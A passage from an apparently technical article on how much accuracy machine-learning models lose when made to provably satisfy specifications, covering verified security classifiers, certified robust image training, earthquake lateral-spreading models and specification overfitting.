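2. A verifier searches for a counterexample to each specification.
3. The fixer turns each counterexample into a constraint on the clauses' numbers and adds it to those from earlier rounds.
4. The fixer trains the whole model for one pass through the data, subject to all these constraints, and returns to step 2.
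5. Once the verifier has proved every specification, the booster adds the next tree.

The verifier is an integer program with a variable for each condition and clause, equal to 1 if the condition or clause holds and 0 if not. Constraints keep the conditions consistent; for example, a website with fewer than two workers must also have fewer than five. A second set of variables describes the other input of the pair, and the solver searches for values that break the specification.

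Chen and colleagues illustrate a round with two features, the use of WebAssembly and the number of web workers. The rule is that more workers must never lower the score. The verifier finds two websites that both use WebAssembly, one with one worker and one with three, where the first gets the higher score. Each website satisfies a single clause, so their scores are just those clauses' numbers, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The new constraint is

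$$R_1 \le R_2$$

The constraint covers every pair of websites that satisfy the same two clauses. The fixer takes a training step to reduce the loss, then moves the numbers to the nearest values that satisfy the constraint. If the step ended at $R_1 = 1.2$ and $R_2 = 0.8$ (invented values), both would become 1.0. This training requires a smooth model, so the fixer temporarily replaces each yes-or-no condition with a steep curve and restores the original form before the next check.

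In this example, one round of fixing is enough. In a second example, about Twitter accounts, the share of tweets with links must not change the score by more than 1, but the verifier finds a change of 1.31 for an account with 2,000 followers. The model still breaks this rule after one round.

The fixer fails if the constraints contradict each other. Chen and colleagues state that the procedure always ends, with either a compliant model or a failure. This would follow from the finite number of clause combinations if the conditions stayed fixed. But the training step can also change the conditions, and Chen and colleagues do not prove the claim for that case.

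### The price of one rule and of several

The table shows test accuracy, and for spam accounts also the share of spammers that the model caught:

| Rules enforced | Spam accounts | Spammers caught | Cryptojacking | Spam links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (XGBoost) | 92.2% | 87.0% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| Monotonicity | 89.8% | 83.2% | 99.8% | 96.4% |
| Stability | 91.8% | 86.0% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
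| High confidence | 91.6% | 86.1% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| Redundancy | 91.0% | 85.5% | not specified | not specified |
| Small neighbourhood | 90.5% | 83.9% | 99.8% | 97.1% |
| All of the above | 89.4% | 81.6% | 98.4% | not reported |

With all five rules, the spam account model lost 2.8 points of accuracy. The share of spammers it caught fell by 5.4 points, while the share of legitimate accounts it flagged rose only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

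The cryptojacking model with four rules still caught every malicious site in the test data, but its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 3.2%. It flagged about 19 of roughly 600 harmless test sites, up from 2. Although accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, users of a browser warning based on the model would see about ten times as many false alarms.

Training compliant models also took longer. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for spam accounts and 3 days for spam links, compared with about a minute for ordinary XGBoost. Most of that time went into finding counterexamples.

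Stricter rules generally reduce performance more. In spam account detection, the stability rule let a cheap feature change the score by up to 8. Lowering that limit to 4 reduced the share of spammers caught from 86.0% to 83.5%, and lowering it to 2 reduced the share to 83.3%.

The training method matters at least as much. Several methods guarantee monotonicity, and Chen and colleagues tried five of them on the same data:

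| Method | Spam accounts | Spam links |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost without constraints | 92.2% | 98.7% |
| XGBoost with monotone constraints | 91.9% | 98.8% |
| Neural network with a slope that is never negative | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| Booster and fixer | 89.8% | 96.4% |
| Neural network without negative weights | 87.6% | 95.3% |
| Linear model without negative weights | 83.5% | 86.7% |

XGBoost with its built-in monotonicity constraints lost 0.3 points on spam accounts and none on spam links, while the linear model lost 8.7 and 12 points. The booster-fixer model lost 2.4 points on spam accounts under the same rule, so most of that loss came from the method rather than the rule itself. The other rules in the first table may also require smaller losses than those listed, but XGBoost has no built-in constraints for them, so a similar comparison isn't available.

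A model can also satisfy the high-confidence rule by ignoring the cheap features. On spam links, a tree ensemble of the same size without those features caught only 79.9% of the spam. The booster-fixer model used those features, complied with the rule and caught 97.6%.

Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on all five rules for spam accounts using DL2, which applies penalties during training but has no verifier. The network's accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 91.8% for an ordinary network, and attacks still found violations of four of the rules.

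### How specifications interact

The losses from enforcing each rule alone do not predict the loss from enforcing the rules together. For spam accounts, the five separate losses add up to 6.3 points, more than twice the 2.8 points lost when the rules are enforced together. For cryptojacking, the separate losses add up to zero, but enforcing the rules together loses 1.4 points.

Part of the discrepancy on spam accounts comes from a different training schedule. The combined model had 6 trees instead of 10, and Chen and colleagues introduced the features in stages. The first tree used only features that no rule mentions, so it satisfied every rule automatically. The next two trees left out the low-cost features, and the two after those left out the features with a monotonicity rule. The last tree used all the features. Chen and colleagues suggest that a similar schedule would have improved the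 model trained for monotonicity alone.

Another reason is that the rules overlap. Redundancy implies high confidence, because an attacker who fails after changing a whole group of features would also fail after changing just one of them. Adding the high-confidence rule therefore doesn't lower accuracy further once a model satisfies redundancy. Kumar's specifications C and D are related in the same way.

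Other overlaps depend on the numbers in the rules. A confidence of 98% corresponds to a score of

$$\ln\frac{0.98}{0.02} \approx 3.9$$

To enforce the high-confidence rule, the fixer requires that the change in each counterexample lower the score by less than 3.9. Every change can be reversed, so if no cheap change lowers the score by more than 3.9, none raises it by more than that either, and the model also satisfies a stability rule with a limit of 8. The fixer imposes this requirement only on the counterexamples it finds, so stability is likely but not guaranteed. The high-confidence model was stable on both Twitter tasks but not on cryptojacking, where the stability limit was 0.1.

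Stability and the small-neighbourhood rule follow a similar pattern:

| Task | Stability limit | Small-neighbourhood limit | What the verifier found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam accounts | 8 | 5 | Enforcing small neighbourhood also gave stability, but not the reverse |
| Spam links | 8 | 15 | Enforcing stability also gave small neighbourhood, but not the reverse |
| Cryptojacking | 0.1 | 0.1 | Enforcing either gave both |

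In each task, enforcing the rule with the lower limit also satisfied the other rule. Neither rule implies the other in general, because one allows a large change to a single feature and the other allows small changes to all of them. An engineer therefore still has to verify a rule that seems to be satisfied by enforcing the other.

A fix for one rule can also break another, as a clamp can break monotonicity. None of Chen and colleagues' fixed models lost a rule that the original XGBoost model satisfied, but the original satisfied only the high-confidence rule on the cryptojacking task. When the fixer enforces several rules together, it keeps the constraints from all of them, which helps to prevent one fix from undoing another.

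### Certified training for image classifiers

Researchers have studied the accuracy lost to compliance most closely in image classifiers. The usual specification is robustness, which means that the network's classification of a given image stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a set limit. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves robustness. Certified accuracy measures proved compliance on the test images but only estimates it for new ones.

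Certified training builds the verifier's bounds into the loss. Instead of the network's output on an image, the loss uses the worst output that the bounds allow for any permitted change to it. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a comparison of such methods, illustrate the bounds with the network

$$y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

for inputs between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put $y$ between 0 and 2, which proves the rule $y \ge 0$. If the rule were $y \ge 0.5$, the bound would miss it by 0.5, and training would adjust the weights to close that gap.

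Simple interval bounds usually work better for training than tighter ones. Tighter bounds can jump or react strongly when the weights change slightly, which makes the loss harder to minimise.

Loose bounds can also penalise a network that already complies. The earlier function $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ never exceeds 0.5, but its interval bound is 1. Under the rule that the output must be at most 0.6, the bounds indicate a violation of 0.4 that does not exist. Newer methods therefore mix two losses. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses

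$$L = (1 - \tau)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \tau\,L_{\text{bounds}}$$

where $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss on the worst input that a falsifier finds, and $\tau$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is never higher than the true worst-case loss and the second is never lower.

The weight moves a model between two extremes, training on attacks alone and training on bounds alone. Mao and colleagues trained the same seven-layer network in different ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pixel value could change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Training on attacks alone gave 88.7% standard accuracy, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Training on bounds alone gave 67.5% standard and 56.0% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP reached 78.8% and 64.4%, higher on both measures than training on bounds alone.

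Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, show what happens in between by lowering the weight on the bounds in steps from 0.05 to 0.0005 on a set of photographs with 200 classes. As the weight fell, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. The two scores therefore conflict only below the weight where certified accuracy peaks.

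### How far the frontier has moved

A method's other settings also affect both scores. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing one model per method is misleading. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each task and compared the resulting Pareto frontiers. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, originally reached 71.5% standard and 54.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. With new settings, it reached 76.8% and 59.9%. Both scores rose by more than 5 points without a new method, so much of the apparent loss of accuracy came from poor tuning.

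Two other studies used distillation, in which a network learns partly from a "teacher" network trained to resist attacks. The student in De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, learns to match the teacher's internal features (CC-Dist). Melis and colleagues' student matches its output probabilities (AD-CERT). The table compares them with earlier methods for pixel changes of up to 2 and up to 8:

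| Training method | Standard, ±2 | Certified, ±2 | Standard, ±8 | Certified, ±8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not measured | 91.3% | not measured |
| Bounds only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 settings | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 settings | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| SABR, 2026 settings | 82.0% | 64.1% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
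| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

SABR calculates bounds only for a small box around the worst input the attack finds. SortNet is a different kind of network, designed to limit how much its output can change when the input changes.

At ±2, the frontier consists of SABR, CC-Dist, AD-CERT and MTL-IBP with the 2026 settings. Moving from SABR to AD-CERT lowers standard accuracy by 2.8 points and raises certified accuracy by only 1 point. Even SABR's standard accuracy is 9.3 points below that of ordinary training, a much larger gap. The best type of network depends on how strict the rule is. At ±8, SortNet's certified accuracy is about 5 points higher than that of any other method in the table, although it is one of the weakest at ±2.

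These scores are probably a little too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, as is common in this field. When they used separate images, every frontier at ±2 was worse, though setting aside a fifth of the training images may explain part of the drop. Small differences between methods also mean little, since CC-Dist certified 59.8% of images instead of about 64% when Melis and colleagues trained it with their own teacher and settings.

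A comparison of teacher and student shows how much accuracy is lost by making compliance provable. At ±2, De Palma's teacher had 88.2% standard accuracy and withstood attacks on 73.3% of test images, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it tried. The student had 81.6% standard accuracy, withstood attacks on 70.7% and was certified on 64.4% of the same 500 images. The teacher is better on both accuracy and compliance if compliance is estimated from attacks, but the student is far more compliant if only a proof counts, and its accuracy is 6.7 points lower. At ±8, the student's accuracy is 23 points lower.

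On handwritten digits with a large permitted change to each image, Mao and colleagues found 452 of 10,000 test images on which six certified models all failed. If the models had failed independently, the expected number would have been about zero.

### Comparing the costs

| Task and method | Compliance proved | Accuracy before and after | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
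| Spam links, monotone XGBoost | whole domain | 98.7% / 98.8% | none | 0.9 |
| Spam accounts, monotone XGBoost | whole domain | 92.2% / 91.9% | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Cryptojacking, four rules | whole domain | 99.8% / 98.4% | 1.4 | 8 |
| Spam accounts, five rules | whole domain | 92.2% / 89.4% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Photographs, ±2, SABR | around 64.1% of test images | 91.3% / 82.0% | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| Photographs, ±8, SortNet | around 40.4% of test images | 91.3% / 54.8% | 36.4 | 5.2 |

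Kumar's fully constrained EBM lost 12.9 points, a loss between those of the two photograph models. COMET's envelope did not change classification accuracy.

The specifications in these studies are very different. Chen and colleagues' security models obey their rules on every input, whereas the photograph models have proofs only around some of the test images. But all 3,072 pixel values in a photograph may change at once, while most of the security rules concern changes to only a few of a model's 7 to 25 features.

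The data also differ in how well they fit the rules. Chen and colleagues chose the direction of each monotonicity rule after measuring how the feature was distributed among spam and harmless links, so the constraints unsurprisingly did not reduce accuracy. Kumar's rule about shaking came from soil mechanics, and the Christchurch data often contradict it.

The ranking also depends on the metric. The strict photograph rule lowered accuracy by the most points, but the four cryptojacking rules increased errors by the largest proportion, because the original model made hardly any mistakes. A third metric is the share of a model's advantage over a constant prediction that the rules remove. A constant prediction would be right on about half of the Twitter accounts, 58% of the Christchurch sites and 10% of the photographs. The five spam account rules removed about 7% of that advantage, the strict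 photograph rule 45%, and the four constraints on Kumar's EBM 58%.

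## Whether the tension is unavoidable

The published numbers show that some of the loss of accuracy was avoidable, although Kumar calls the trade-off among the 33 variants persistent. Specifications A, C and D can hold with almost no loss of accuracy, so only B, the rule about shaking, may conflict with accuracy on the Christchurch data.

### From an empty corner to a general claim

The finding itself is narrow: among the variants studied, no model above 80% accuracy complied with the full specification set. A general tension between accuracy and compliance follows only if four other statements are true:

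- The variants represent what is attainable.
- The compliance score covers the whole specification set.
- The fixes were the cheapest that would have worked.
- Test accuracy measures what matters to the people who use the model.

The variants cover only a small part of what is attainable. They come from two model families, and Kumar tried only one kind of fix on them, monotone constraints. No variant leaves out a feature, although the easiest way to satisfy B is to leave out shaking, since a model without that input gives the same output at every level of shaking.

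Rathje and Durante (2020), in *On the Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Predict Lateral Spreading Displacement*, trained such a model on 1,702 Christchurch sites. They left out shaking because it varied little in their study area and might have misled the algorithm. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, classified 88% of sites correctly using only distance, slope and groundwater depth. A support vector machine, another type of classifier, reached 65% with the same features.

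The 88% isn't directly comparable with Kumar's figures, because the sample is smaller and contains almost equal numbers of sites that did and did not spread. Rathje and Durante also chose the model's settings by accuracy, which can slightly inflate the result. Still, it shows that a model can satisfy B by design and be right far more than 70.5% of the time on some Christchurch data. Repeating the exercise on all 7,291 sites would help to put an upper limit on the accuracy lost by satisfying B, because the best model that satisfies B is at least as accurate as the best model that ignores shaking.

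The chart's compliance score covers only B, which is a separate problem. The solver checked five models against all four rules, and none complied, even the one with only 67.2% accuracy, so high accuracy can't be the only reason they failed.

The fixes also restricted the models more than the rules required. B needs only the constraint on shaking, but the boosted trees also had constraints on depth and distance, and those cannot guarantee A or C. The measured loss of accuracy therefore includes the effect of these extra constraints.

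### Where the lost accuracy goes

We can split the cost of compliance into three parts. Let $a(\mathcal{F})$ be the highest accuracy on new cases that any function of the available features can reach. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the functions that satisfy the specifications, $\mathcal{M}$ the functions that the chosen type of model can represent, and $g$ the model that comes out of the fix. Then

$$a(\mathcal{F}) - a(g) = \underbrace{a(\mathcal{F}) - a(\mathcal{C})}_{\text{conflict}} + \underbrace{a(\mathcal{C}) - a(\mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{C})}_{\text{model limits}} + \underbrace{a(\mathcal{M} \cap \mathcal{C}) - a(g)}_{\text{needless restriction}}$$

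- Conflict means that the rule forbids predictions that the data support. Better training cannot remove it. Only a different rule, different data or a new feature can.
- Model limits arise when the best compliant function exists but this type of model cannot represent it, as can happen with a ReLU network without negative weights.
- Needless restriction means that the fix forbids more than the rule does, or that training fails to find the best compliant model.

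None of the three can be negative. But engineers usually report the drop in accuracy from the original model, which is itself less accurate than the best possible function. If the original model learned a lot of noise, a correction can remove more error than it adds, so the error falls, as it did for COMET on house prices.

### A conflict that no loop can remove

Suppose that shaking is the only feature and has three equally common levels. Spreading occurs at 30% of weakly shaken sites, 70% of moderately shaken sites and 40% of strongly shaken sites. The most accurate classifier predicts the more common outcome at each level, so it is right for 70%, 70% and 60% of sites, or 66.7% on average. It violates B because its prediction changes from "yes" to "no" as shaking increases from moderate to strong.

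A classifier that satisfies B can switch only from "no" to "yes", so there are four candidates:

| Prediction for weak, moderate and strong shaking | Accuracy | Satisfies B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no, yes, no | 66.7% | no |
| no, yes, yes | 60.0% | yes |
| no, no, no | 53.3% | yes |
| no, no, yes | 46.7% | yes |
| yes, yes, yes | 46.7% | yes |

Requiring B lowers accuracy by 6.7 points here, and the entire loss comes from the conflict between B and accuracy. More training data would only make the estimates of the three rates more precise. More rounds of the loop could not help either, because the table already contains every compliant classifier.

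A new feature can remove the conflict. Suppose that shaking has no effect at these levels, and that 80% of sites on low ground spread, compared with 20% on high ground. Suppose also that low ground accounts for one in six weakly shaken sites, five in six moderately shaken sites and two in six strongly shaken sites. The overall rates of spreading are then 30%, 70% and 40%. A classifier that uses elevation can predict "yes" on low ground and "no" on high ground. It satisfies B and is right 80% of the time, more often than the best classifier that uses only shaking.

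The Christchurch data partly resemble this example. Hsiao and colleagues reported spreading rates in 2024 for two ranges of shaking, with slightly different limits for high ground:

| Shaking | Lower sites that spread | Higher sites that spread | Elevation limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.43 to 0.47 g | 44% | 77% | 3 m |
| 0.47 to 0.50 g | 58% | 16% | 4 m |

On lower ground, spreading became more common with stronger shaking, as B would suggest. The pattern reversed on higher ground, where the 77% comes from the labels that the New Zealand Geotechnical Database contradicts. Knowing the elevation is not enough to solve the problem, because the 2026 model by Hsiao and colleagues included it and the model's curve for shaking still dropped to strongly negative values above 0.51 g.

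It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy that Kumar's models lose under B is due to conflict. In the invented example, sites at different levels of shaking are otherwise identical, but no two Christchurch sites differ only in shaking. So if no two sites with different outcomes share the same depth, distance and slope, a function could ignore shaking, memorise the outcome for each combination of the other three values, and fit the data perfectly while satisfying B. Such a function would be useless for new sites. The conflict is real only if spreading becomes rarer with stronger shaking among sites that have the same depth, distance and slope, and a model can estimate this only by comparing roughly similar sites. The 9.6 points that the EBM lost to the shaking constraint may therefore reflect model limits and needless restriction as well as conflict.

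### A clamp that enforces A, C and D

For the other three rules, a clamp can reduce the loss of accuracy to almost zero. Kumar did not test a clamp, so this is an inference from the published results.

Take the EBM with only shaking constrained, which has 70.5% accuracy and a proof of B. Call its logit $f$. Let $R$ contain every site that meets the premise of A or C:

$$R = \{x \in X : g > 5\} \cup \{x \in X : \ell > 2.5 \text{ and } p < 0.35\}$$

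The corrected system replaces positive logits with zero inside $R$ and changes nothing elsewhere:

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} \min(f(x),\ 0) & \text{if } x \in R \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A and C hold because $h$ is never positive in $R$. D holds because C implies it.

B needs more care, since a clamp can break monotonicity. Take two sites $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in shaking, with $p \le p'$. We need $h(x) \le h(x')$. The important fact is that reducing the shaking never takes a site out of $R$. The condition for A does not mention shaking, and the condition for C requires it to be weak. So if $x'$ is in $R$, then $x$ is too, which leaves three cases:

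- Both sites are in $R$. Since $f(x) \le f(x')$, replacing positive values with zero keeps the order, so $h(x) \le h(x')$.
- Only $x$ is in $R$. The clamp can lower its logit but not raise it, so $h(x) \le f(x) \le f(x') = h(x')$.
- Neither site is in $R$. Then $h$ equals $f$ at both, and $f$ satisfies B.

The combined system therefore provably satisfies all four specifications. The proof would fail for a rule that required a low output under strong shaking, because the clamp could then lower the more strongly shaken site's score below the other site's score.

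Accuracy can change only at sites inside $R$. In the region for C, none of the four training sites spread, so the clamp could only correct errors there. At the same proportion, about one of the 1,459 test sites should fall in that region. For A, the share of sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m has a rough upper limit of 1.8%, because 117 of the 6,505 sites in the 2024 data from Hsiao and colleagues have groundwater deeper than 3.70 m.

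In the worst case, these sites are all deeper than 5 m, they all spread, and the model predicted them all correctly. The clamp would then lower accuracy by about 1.9 points for both regions together, if the test data have the same proportions. The loss is probably much smaller, and if A is correct, the clamp may raise accuracy slightly. The dataset is public, so anyone with the trained model could calculate the exact effect.

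The same clamp also works on the unconstrained trees, except that they still violate B:

| Model | Specifications proved | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most accurate boosted trees, with clamp | A, C, D | at least about 82.3% |
| Baseline boosted trees, with clamp | A, C, D | at least about 80.6% |
| EBM with shaking constrained, with clamp | A, B, C, D | at least about 68.6% |
| Fully constrained EBM, no clamp | B, C, D | 67.2% |

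Even in the worst case, the clamped EBM is more accurate than the fully constrained one and satisfies one more rule. The constraints on depth, distance and slope were therefore unnecessary, at least if the only goal is to satisfy these four rules. The clamped trees show that a model can satisfy rules A, C and D and still be more than 80% accurate.

This does not put a model in the empty corner, because the trees would also have to satisfy B. An engineer could apply a lower envelope after the clamp, so that each site gets the lowest score that the clamped model gives it at the same or stronger shaking. This step would not need a solver, because a tree's output changes only at its thresholds and a program can check every interval between them. The result would satisfy all four rules. But the baseline learned to associate strong shaking with safety, and the envelope would extend those low scores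 to weaker shaking. This could make the model inaccurate, and an engineer would have to test it to find out.

### The dispute over robust image classifiers

Researchers have also argued over whether accuracy must conflict with robustness to small changes in the input. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the two conflict in an artificial task.

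Half of the cases in this task are positive and half are negative. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000. Each is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.03 in positive cases and −0.03 in negative ones. Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise, so a classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

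An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the averages from +0.03 to −0.03. The weak features of a positive case then look exactly like those of a negative case, and the classifier misclassifies about 99.9% of cases.

Other classifiers can do better under attack, but only by giving up ordinary accuracy. Consider cases whose weak features look positive. Let $u$ be the probability that the classifier answers "negative" when the strong feature is +1, and $v$ the probability that it does so when the strong feature is −1. For positive cases without an attack, the error rate is $0.95u + 0.05v$. For negative cases that the attacker has disguised, "negative" is the correct answer and the strong feature is usually −1, so the accuracy is $0.05u + 0.95v$. These are linked by

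$$0.05u + 0.95v \ \le\ 19\,(0.95u + 0.05v)$$

The same holds with the classes swapped. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19 times the ordinary error rate, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked cases. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack. More data would not change the limit, because it follows from the task itself.

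Tsipras and colleagues also found a conflict between accuracy and robustness on real images. Training against attacks improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly for handwritten digits. With more images the benefit disappeared, and the robust models eventually became less accurate than ordinary ones.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images do not resemble the artificial task. They measured how far apart images of different classes are, taking the largest difference in any pixel value as the distance:

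| Images | Permitted change per pixel | Smallest distance between classes in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Larger photographs (part of ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last two rows leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the permitted change. A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class would therefore be both accurate and robust. If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, an image that moves by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in these image tasks. Their theorem does not apply to the artificial task, because its classes overlap.

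The two theorems do not contradict each other, since they make different assumptions about the data. Building the classifier in the second theorem also requires knowing where each class lies, including images that nobody has labelled. The measurements show that images of different classes are far apart, but not that a new image is close to a known image of its own class. An accurate and compliant classifier may exist even if nobody can learn it from the available data, as with the function that memorises the Christchurch sites.

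Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 93.8% accuracy on new images but 0% under attack. A robust training method called TRADES reached 99.8% on its training images, but only 85.6% on new ones and 46.6% under attack. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce memorisation, raised accuracy on new images to 86.4% and accuracy under attack to 49.0%. The improvement was larger on images of house numbers, where accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1%, and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Part of the loss in accuracy was therefore avoidable, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 remained about 7 points below that of ordinary training. The robustness figures are estimated from attacks rather than proven.

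*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also traces the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that work on new images, and emphasises the amount of training data. This is compatible with the finding that robust training hurts accuracy most on large datasets, because more data can improve both robust and ordinary models but improve the ordinary ones faster.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) points out that higher accuracy on ordinary inputs can reduce accuracy on disturbed ones. Suppose a disturbance reverses 60% of a two-class model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A model with 90% accuracy on ordinary inputs is then right on $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 42\%$ of disturbed inputs, while one with 60% accuracy is right on 48%. Further training for accuracy would not help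 here, because the disturbance reverses more than half of the model's answers.

*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) offers a third explanation, which is that high accuracy often depends on shortcuts, correlations that hold in the training environment but may fail elsewhere. Methods that discourage shortcuts therefore lose accuracy on data from the original environment. The paper proposes relying instead on the causes of the outcome, which remain informative when conditions change. This explanation fits the earthquake models well, because strong shaking makes spreading more likely, but in Christchurch it happened to coincide with safer ground.

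### When the test data share the bias

A shortcut that works on the training data also works on test data from the same source, so a model that obeys a correct rule can have lower test accuracy than one that uses the shortcut.

Suppose the example with three levels of shaking is extended to a second city, where all strongly shaken sites are on low ground, so that 80% of them spread, and the rates at the other two levels stay the same. The accuracy of "no, yes, no", the best classifier in the first city, falls from 66.7% to 53.3%, while that of the best monotone classifier, "no, yes, yes", rises from 60.0% to 73.3%. Anyone who tested only in the first city would have chosen the classifier that is less accurate in the second.

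Kumar's comparison uses a single earthquake, so it cannot rule out such a reversal. This casts doubt on the measured loss of accuracy but does not show that there is no loss. The constraints might also remove patterns that hold in other cities.

Errors near the cutoff between classes add noise. The cutoff in the Christchurch data is 0.3 m because smaller movements could not be reliably distinguished from no movement. Hsiao and colleagues describe a site that moved 0.259 m and is therefore labeled "no spreading". Their model gave it a 76.6% probability of spreading, which counts as an error, although they consider the label ambiguous.

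Accuracy also counts a false alarm and a missed hazard as equally bad. When Hsiao and colleagues edited their model by hand in 2026, the edit corrected 56 test predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong. Of these new errors, 78 were false alarms at sites the original model had correctly classified as safe. False alarms rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of test sites, while missed spreading fell from 13.2% to 12.8%. The edited model would be the better choice only if missing a site were at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting could be reasonable for a hospital, but not for a first survey of a whole city.

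### When the rule is wrong

Verification does not test whether a specification is true. If the specification is wrong, the correction loop makes the model worse and then proves that it follows the wrong rule everywhere. Kumar notes that the guarantees apply to the model, not to the ground itself.

The data provide little support for C, because only four training sites meet its premise. Even if a fifth of all such sites spread, four chosen at random would all stay in place 41% of the time. The case for C therefore depends mostly on engineering knowledge.

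Slightly different limits would have made C conflict with the records. The site on the small stream spread, although its recorded distance from the river was 2.1 km and its shaking was only 0.367 g. If C had applied beyond 2 km and below 0.37 g, it would have required the model to classify this site as safe. That prediction would be wrong, even though the physical idea behind the rule might still be right, because the site was close to water and the distance given to the model did not reflect this.

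When a fix causes a large drop in accuracy, an engineer should look at the cases it newly gets wrong and check whether the rule is false, the labels are wrong or a feature is missing. For B, that search leads to elevation, soil type and disputed labels, so the drop is not good evidence against the rule. A small drop doesn't prove that a rule is right, because a false rule about rare cases may have little effect on test accuracy.

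### Learning specifications from data

Writing good specifications takes expertise that is not always available. Chen, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Design Specifications (Student Abstract)*, propose creating them from data and then verifying the model against them. They aim to prove safe behaviour while keeping the false positive rate as low as possible.

Wiegand et al. (2024), in *What Are the Rules?*, use data compression to search for constraints. Good rules shorten the description of the data, because cases that follow them need less explanation. Each rule also takes space to state, so it must save more than that. An exact search would be impractical, so their program, URPILS, builds the set of rules greedily. In tests on planning and constraint problems, it found shorter and more accurate rules than earlier methods and was less affected by noise.

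Neither approach can remove a bias that runs through the data. In Christchurch, most of the very strongly shaken sites did not spread, so a program that tolerates exceptions might produce the rule that very strong shaking is safe. A model could satisfy that rule with little or no loss of accuracy, because the rule describes the same pattern that an accurate model would learn. The small loss would not indicate whether the rule is true. Learned rules are more useful as suggestions for an expert to accept or reject. Even a false rule can help, because it reveals a pattern in the data that needs an explanation.

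### Meeting the specification but not its purpose

Even a correct rule usually captures only part of what people want. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) distinguish requirements, such as fairness or robustness, from the specifications used to represent them. They define specification overfitting as improving a specified measure at the expense of the main task, another specification or the original requirement. A model that always predicts no spreading is an extreme case, because it complies fully but never warns of a hazard.

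Roth and colleagues examined 74 papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured an additional specification. Researchers tried to improve the measure in 62 of them, but only 48 papers studied how this affected other measures. Fifty-nine gave no advice on how developers should use the results, and only one made a concrete recommendation for building a better system overall.

Regulation can increase the pressure to optimise for a specification. Under the EU's AI Act, a system that meets the recognised technical standards is presumed to meet the related legal requirements. Roth and colleagues argue that the Act assumes both that every requirement has an accurate measure and that changing a system to satisfy that measure will not harm its overall performance. The Christchurch models show that the second assumption can fail. The fully constrained EBM satisfied more rules than any other model Kumar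 checked, but was the least accurate of all 33.

Engineers guard against ordinary overfitting by keeping some data out of training. They could likewise leave a few specifications out of the loop and check them only at the end. For example, the loop could enforce A and C, and the final check could test whether risk also falls with distance. If a model meets the specifications it was trained on but fails related ones, it has probably learned to satisfy their wording rather than the physical relationship behind them.
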